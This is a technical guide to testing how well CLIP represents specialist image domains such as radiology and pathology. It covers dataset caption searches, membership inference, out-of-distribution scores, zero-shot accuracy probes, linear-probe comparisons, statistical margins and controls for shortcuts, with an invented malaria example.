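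The search has to use a public dataset because OpenAI's is not public. LAION (2024) offers Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion image-text pairs. It replaces LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in December 2023 because some links led to images of child sexual abuse. Users have to state their affiliation to get access. DataComp's CommonPool is more than twice as large, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits the personal data in it. Both datasets are lists of image links and captions, so the captions can be searched without downloading the images, but some links no longer work. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, recovered about 80 per cent of the images in part of CommonPool.

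The first step is to list the domain's terms, including synonyms and abbreviations, and count the captions that contain them. The next is to look at a random sample of the matching pictures, because many may not be the right kind of image. If 5,000 captions match and 12 of 100 sampled pictures are radiographs, the set holds roughly 600 radiographs captioned with that term, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,000. Udandarao and colleagues automated this check of both captions and pictures using an image tagger, but a tagger may not recognise specialist images.

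Researchers can also search by picture. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) describes software that embeds a picture or a phrase with a large CLIP model and finds the LAION-5B entries with the most similar embeddings. LAION later took down LAION-5B and its known derivatives, so users may have to build their own index, which the same software can do. Few laboratories can embed all five billion pictures, but many could embed the few thousand whose captions matched.

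*Quilt-1M* (2023), a collection of pathology images with text, used such a search to retrieve the 3,000 LAION-5B entries most similar to each of 1,000 pathology pairs. Of a possible three million different pairs, only 22,682 remained after duplicates and non-English captions were removed, presumably because many of the searches returned the same pictures. The remaining pairs make up about four in every million in LAION-5B.

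A nearest-image search always returns the number of results requested, even if the image set contains nothing relevant, so someone who knows the domain has to check the results. The search also measures similarity using CLIP's own embeddings. If CLIP places stained tissue close to pink wallpaper, the results will include wallpaper and may miss real slides. Repeating the search with an encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, is a useful check.

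If a domain's terms are almost absent from the captions of a public web dataset, this suggests that CLIP may represent the domain poorly. This applies even to OpenAI's model, because concepts that are rare in one web dataset are usually rare in the others. Finding many matches is weaker evidence that CLIP represents the domain well, because the captions may be too vague to help. A term may also be scarce because a CLIP filter removed the pairs that contained it, as *Who's in and who's out?* found for pictures of some groups of people. CommonPool lists a CLIP score for every pair, so a laboratory can check for this by counting its terms in the whole pool and again among the high-scoring pairs.

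### Membership tests

Because OpenAI's data are closed, testers may try to infer from CLIP's behaviour whether it trained on a given image, which privacy researchers call membership inference. The simplest method treats an image-caption pair with a high cosine similarity as a likely member of the training set, because training raises the similarity between each image and its caption.

Such methods appear to work extremely well in published tests on CLIP. These tests usually take a model trained on LAION-400M and check whether a method can tell LAION image-text pairs from pairs in other datasets. Gomez repeated this test, then set aside a random sample of pairs from CommonPool and trained a new CLIP model on 400 million of the others. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for CLIP models of the same size. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing.

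| Method | LAION against other datasets | Training pairs against held-out pairs from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| captions only, without using CLIP | 98.4 | 50.1 |
| cosine similarity | 75.9 | 51.1 |
| classifier trained on embeddings of likely members | 93.5 | 50.1 |
| similarity averaged while parts of the network are randomly off | 98.3 | 52.6 |
| loss and its gradient | 88.8 | 53.5 |

In the first row, a classifier that used only the captions, not CLIP, could tell the datasets apart almost perfectly. The other methods could therefore succeed by recognising a dataset's style, which explains why their performance collapsed when both groups came from the same pool.

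Gomez also explains why so little of the real signal is left. In each pass through $N$ training pairs, a single pair contributes only about $1/N$ of the weight update. After $T$ passes, the average similarity of training pairs can exceed that of unseen pairs by at most

$$\Delta_N\le\frac{2\eta TL}{\tau N}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $\tau$ is the temperature in the loss, and $L$ limits how fast a similarity can change as the weights change. With 4 million training pairs, the similarity method reached an AUROC of 94.1 per cent. With 40 million it reached 62.5, and with 400 million 51.1.

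A high membership score for a hospital's radiographs would show, at most, that they resemble the training data more than the comparison images do. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure how often such a test is wrong without comparable data known to be outside the training set. At a minimum, a test should beat a classifier that never uses the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) applied this kind of check to existing tests. If all the images outside the training set are newer than the model, such a classifier can identify them by date alone.

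### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score is supposed to flag inputs unlike those a classifier was built for. A common version for CLIP compares the image with every class name, converts the similarities $s_j$ into probabilities and takes the largest:

$$S=\max_j\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

A low value means that no class name stands out. Low values on a set of tissue slides do not necessarily mean that CLIP had never seen tissue.

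Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested how well this score works on medical images in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025). In the test on eye images, for example, the classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy. They checked whether the score flagged other eye diseases, the same classes photographed with a wider-angle camera, and everyday photographs from ImageNet. The table shows AUROC in per cent for general CLIP.

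| Images | Telling the two classes apart | Flagging another disease | Flagging the same classes from another camera, scanner or organ | Flagging everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye photographs | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 99.8 |
| chest radiographs | 46.6 | 42.3 | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| lung tissue | 76.0 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 99.8 |

CLIP separated everyday photographs from medical images almost perfectly but couldn't tell a healthy eye from a diseased one. The score of 30.6 is worse than chance because CT scans usually got more confident scores than the radiographs the classifier was set up for. Specialised training helped with diagnosis but not much with unfamiliar diseases. FLAIR, a model trained on eye photographs, scored 94.3 on the two eye classes and 53.9 on flagging other eye diseases.

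*COOkeD* (2025) reports a similar weakness outside medicine. On texture images, a small network trained on the textures was much better than zero-shot CLIP at spotting textures from outside the known classes. CLIP's score can still work for easier cases, such as rejecting a holiday photograph uploaded to a radiology system by mistake.

### Estimate zero-shot accuracy with few or no labels

The next tests estimate CLIP's performance directly. Robbins, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Zero-Shot?*, propose one that needs only the names of the classes. GPT-4o writes varied captions for each class, and an image generator draws twenty pictures from them. One of their scores asks whether the difference between two classes points the same way for pictures as for text. For generated picture $k$ of class $i$, it is

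$$s_k=\min_{j\ne i}\cos\big(I_{ik}-\bar I_j,\;T_i-T_j\big)$$

where $\bar I_j$ is the average image embedding of class $j$ and $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the text embeddings of the class names. This is the CLIP direction score from image editing, applied to the most confusing alternative class. Robbins and colleagues add a second score, which is high if the pictures of a class lie close together, near their name and far from other classes.

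The paper compares the combined score with CLIP's actual accuracy on each class in ten datasets, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rank the classes identically. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 and was 0.55 on aerial images. Using written descriptions instead of pictures lowered the correlation on most datasets, to 0.34 on the aerial images. The paper reports that the combined score beats classifying the generated pictures with CLIP, but its results for CLIP do not support this. The simpler method was ahead on five datasets and behind on four, and its average correlation was 0.51, against 0.53 for the combined score.

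The generator is the weak point for expert images. When Robbins and colleagues asked for an aircraft called the Tornado, it drew a storm, so the predicted accuracy was low although CLIP recognised the real aircraft well. A user would notice that mistake and could correct the prompt. A generator trained on few fluorescence micrographs may draw images that look good but are wrong. CLIP may still give these images the intended labels, because both models learned the same associations from similar web data, and the estimate will then be too high. None of the ten datasets is medical, so the size of this error is unknown. An expert should check the generated images and ignore the estimate if they are wrong.

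#### The one-shot probe

*Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?* (Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues, 2026) uses one real labelled picture per class instead of generated pictures. One example is ekwang, a dish in a dataset of African food photographs. GPT-5-Nano receives the picture and its label and writes a plausible caption. A language model then writes five more captions that suit other, similar-looking classes in the same dataset. CLIP embeds the picture and the six captions, which gives six cosine similarities. Six more come from the usual zero-shot prompts, one with the right label ("a photo of ekwang") and five with labels drawn at random from the other classes.

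If CLIP represents ekwang well, the right caption and the right label should be clearly more similar to the picture than the wrong ones. A ridge regression turns the twelve similarities $s_1,\dots,s_{12}$ into a predicted accuracy:

$$\hat y=b+\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_ks_k$$

Training chooses $b$ and the weights $w_k$ to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$ on large weights. The twelve similarities tend to rise and fall together, so without the penalty the regression could give them huge weights that cancel out. Vorster and colleagues fitted the regression on eleven datasets for which they knew CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, including everyday objects, flowers, pets, aircraft, traffic signs, digits and satellite images. They then applied it to five others.

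| Held-out dataset | Classes | Random guessing (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Food | 6 | 16.7 | 41.2 | 38.2 |
| Beans (healthy and diseased leaves) | 3 | 33.3 | 26.1 | 39.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 1.0 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 91.7 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 1.0 | 74.4 | 83.8 |

The predictions correlate with the true accuracies at 0.96, with a root-mean-square error of 10.4 points. Predicting the same figure for all five datasets would give an error of at least 24 points, so the probe helps. Writing the captions for African Food took 83 seconds and cost $0.006.

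The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks. With only five datasets, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The true accuracies also fall into two groups, two near 40 per cent and three between 84 and 92. Putting each dataset in the correct group and predicting the same accuracy for the whole group would give a correlation of 0.99. Within the groups, the probe wrongly ranked African Food above Beans and Caltech-101 above CIFAR-10.

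The generated captions add little to the correlation, which was already 0.95 with only the six standard prompts, though the typical error was 15.0 points. With only the six captions, the correlation was 0.85 and the typical error was 14.5 points.

For Beans, the regression predicted 26.1 per cent, which is below the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing. It can predict scores below chance because the number of classes isn't among its inputs. The probe still correctly indicated that CLIP would do poorly on Beans, which is what a user needs to know, since CLIP's true score was only about 6 points above guessing.

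Vorster and colleagues tested a single CLIP model. Other models produce similarities on different scales, so anyone using one would have to measure its accuracy on the eleven datasets and fit the regression again. The five held-out sets also contain only ordinary photographs. For a radiograph, the language model's knowledge of radiology would limit the quality of the captions. It is sensible to repeat the probe with several different pictures per class to see how much the result changes, and to use the probe only to sort domains into promising and unpromising.

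The paper's title is about whether a domain is underrepresented in the pretraining data, but the probe predicts zero-shot accuracy, which can be low for other reasons, such as badly placed text embeddings.

Someone choosing among several CLIP-style models could also try the method in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2024), which predicts their zero-shot performance on a task. Across 17 models, including BiomedCLIP, QuiltNet and BioCLIP, its predictions were better on average than those of the methods it was compared with.

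### Label a small test set

A few hundred labelled images give a much firmer answer. If a classifier has true accuracy $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent images, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 test images and an accuracy of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way. At 90 per cent accuracy it is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, so reducing it from 7 points to 3.5 takes 800 images.

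These margins apply to the whole test set. If it has ten classes with 20 images each, the margin for a single class is about 22 points at 50 per cent accuracy, which is too wide to tell which classes CLIP confuses. Rare classes need deliberate sampling, because a disease with a prevalence of 2 per cent will appear in about four of 200 consecutive patients.

Images from the same patient are not independent. If each patient contributes $m$ of the $n$ images and the results within a patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of images is about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For 200 images from 40 patients with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 67, and the margin of error grows from 7 to 12 points. It is better to label one image from each of 200 patients.

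Comparing two encoders on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose that out of 200 images, encoder A alone is right on 30 and encoder B alone is right on 14. A leads by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6.4, so the lead is probably real. If each encoder had been tested on a different set of 200 images, the margin would have been nearly 10 points, and the lead could easily have been due to chance.

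A second expert should label the test images too, without seeing the first expert's labels. If the two agree on only 70 per cent of them, a classifier that scores 68 per cent may be about as good as the labels allow.

### Compare five classifiers on the same images

The next test needs a separate set of labelled images for training, ideally 50 or more per class and from different patients. Each of these classifiers then labels the same test images:

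1. zero-shot CLIP, with several wordings per class
2. a linear probe on CLIP's frozen image embeddings
3. a linear classifier on the raw pixels of a shrunken copy of each image
4. a linear probe on a general encoder trained without text, such as DINOv3
5. a linear probe on a specialised encoder, if one exists for this kind of image

It is best to decide in advance what counts as low and high accuracy. Low could mean within the margin of error of random guessing, and high could mean accurate enough for the intended use.

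| Zero-shot CLIP | Probe on CLIP | Probe on specialised encoder | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | high | the image embeddings separate the classes, but the class names lie in the wrong place | keep CLIP and use the probe, or adapt the text embeddings |
| low | low | high | CLIP's embeddings lack the distinction, or hold it too faintly for this number of labels | use the specialised encoder, or fine-tune CLIP |
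| low | low | low | the images don't show the difference clearly, the labels are poor, or there are too few of them | check agreement between experts, add labels, raise the resolution |
| high | low | either | the probe has too few training images | add labels |
| high | high | high | CLIP may suit the domain | look for shortcuts before relying on it |

The laboratory can train the probe on 25, 50 and 100 images per class to help tell whether the embeddings lack the needed information or the probe has too few labels. If accuracy is still rising at 100, more labels may well help.

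The raw-pixel classifier shows how easy the task is. If it does as well as the probe on CLIP, brightness or colour is probably enough to tell the classes apart, and a high score from the probe is weak evidence that CLIP represents the domain.

The text-free encoder helps explain why CLIP fails. If it scores high where CLIP scores low, a lack of such images on the web can't be the whole explanation, because that encoder was also trained mostly on web images. The captions may have taught CLIP to ignore the relevant detail, although the two encoders may also differ in other ways, such as patch size.

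### Controls

Zero-shot accuracy depends on how the labels are phrased, often unpredictably. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) tested several CLIP models and several sets of category descriptions on sorting images of document pages by type. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 35.7 per cent, and neither the model nor the set of descriptions clearly explained the variation. A fair test uses perhaps ten wordings and reports the average and the range. Anyone who wants to use the best wording should choose it on the training images, since choosing it on the test images inflates the score. Labels for healthy tissue should include "clear lungs" as well as "no pleural effusion", because text encoders handle "no" badly.

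A feature 10 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel radiograph is about 1 pixel wide after the image shrinks to 224 by 224, too small for any encoder to make much use of. The laboratory can repeat the test with a higher input resolution or with crops around the region of interest. If CLIP improves sharply, its poor results were partly due to how the images were prepared. All the encoders should receive the same crops, and the crops must not depend on the label.

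A random split puts images from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising a scanner or a stain. The test images should come from a hospital, microscope or telescope that supplied no training images. In the leukaemia study, a perfect score on a random split collapsed on cells from new collections. If all the images of a disease come from one hospital, no split will solve the problem, and the laboratory has to collect images from other hospitals.

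A probe may rely on shortcuts, which are features an expert wouldn't use for the diagnosis, such as printed letters, rulers or borders. One test is to cover the same area in every image with a plain patch and measure accuracy again. It is often more revealing to hide the part that matters, such as the lungs, and leave the rest. If the probe can still find pneumonia with the lungs hidden, it is using something else. A third test is to copy a mark from one hospital's images onto another's and count how many predictions change.

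### An invented example

Suppose a clinic wants to sort pictures of red blood cells into four classes: uninfected cells, and cells infected with the malaria parasite at one of three stages. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The numbers that follow are invented.

The clinic first searches Re-LAION-5B and finds 40,000 captions containing "malaria". Of 100 sampled pictures, 97 show mosquitoes, maps or pills and 3 show blood cells. None of those 3 captions gives the stage of the parasite. The one-shot probe predicts an accuracy of 31 per cent. Neither result is encouraging, but the image embeddings might still be useful with labels.

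The clinic then labels 400 cells for training and tests the five classifiers on 200 more, first from the same clinics as the training cells and then from a clinic that supplied none of them. Each test set has 50 cells per class.

| Classifier | Same clinics (%) | New clinic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| zero-shot CLIP | 27 | 26 |
| raw pixels | 52 | 29 |
| probe on CLIP | 74 | 49 |
| probe on a text-free general encoder | 76 | 58 |
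| probe on a blood-cell encoder | 90 | 86 |

Colour seems to give away part of the answer, since raw pixels reach 52 per cent, twice the guessing rate. The probe on CLIP still scores 45 per cent when the clinic blanks out the cells and leaves only the background. One clinic, which uses a darker stain, supplied most of the cells in the last stage. The pattern in the first column, where zero-shot CLIP is low and the probe is high, is therefore not enough reason for the clinic to keep CLIP and blame the class names.

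That advantage disappears in the second column. Raw pixels score close to chance, and the probe on CLIP scores 49 per cent, far below the blood-cell encoder. The pattern is now a low score for zero-shot CLIP, a low score for the probe and a high score for the specialised encoder.

The clinic tries two controls on the new-clinic images. Ten prompt wordings give zero-shot accuracies between 21 and 34 per cent, so changing the wording alone won't fix the low accuracy. Cropping each picture so that the cell fills the frame raises the accuracy of the probe on CLIP from 49 to 61 per cent, so some of CLIP's disadvantage came from small cells and coarse patches. The blood-cell encoder stays at 86 per cent with the same crops.

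A gap of 25 points on 200 images is too large to be chance, so the clinic should use the blood-cell encoder. If that encoder didn't exist, the next thing to try would be fine-tuning CLIP with LoRA, on more than 400 labelled cells if possible. The comparison wouldn't show that CLIP scored low because the web has too few malaria pictures.

### Testing an image editor

An editor that uses CLIP needs other tests. CLIP's own score isn't enough to judge the editor if CLIP was also used to train it or filter its data.

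An easy first test uses real images and no editor. A hospital collects pairs of radiographs from patients who developed a pleural effusion between two visits, and pairs from patients in whom nothing changed. It then computes the CLIP direction score for "pleural effusion" on each pair. If the scores of the two groups overlap almost completely, with an AUROC near 50 per cent, the score can't be used to tell whether an edit added an effusion. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the score detects effusions, because it could come from drains and other equipment that tend to appear along with the disease.

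*An independent classifier.* The next test checks whether a classifier trained on real radiographs, without CLIP embeddings, gives edited images the intended diagnosis. The classifier first has to be accurate on real images from another hospital. It should also be tested on diseased images with and without drains, because it may have learned shortcuts. If it relies on drains, it will give the intended diagnosis even when the edit adds only a drain. Comparing its predictions before and after the edit is better than using only the prediction for the edited image, because it may already have classified the original as diseased.

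Experts should judge the results without knowing which method made each image, as two readers did in Afaq and Raza's study. Including real follow-up radiographs and unedited images shows how often the readers object to images with nothing wrong. The readers should record separately whether the requested change is present and whether anything else changed, because an editing model could add the requested effusion but also remove a pacemaker. Small studies can easily miss rare errors. If the readers find no unintended changes in 60 edits, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.

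*Unedited regions.* If a radiologist marks the region $M$ that the edit may alter, the average change per pixel everywhere else is

$$D=\frac{1}{|\bar M|}\sum_{p\notin M}|x'_p-x_p|$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the original and edited images and $|\bar M|$ is the number of pixels outside the region. Many editors compress and rebuild the whole image, so $D$ is above zero even when they change nothing else. Running the original through the same compression without an edit gives the value to compare it with. An average can also hide a small but serious change, such as a missing pacemaker wire, so it is worth looking at a map of the differences as well. Some real findings do alter distant parts of the image, for example when a large effusion pushes the heart to one side, and the radiologist has to include those parts in $M$.
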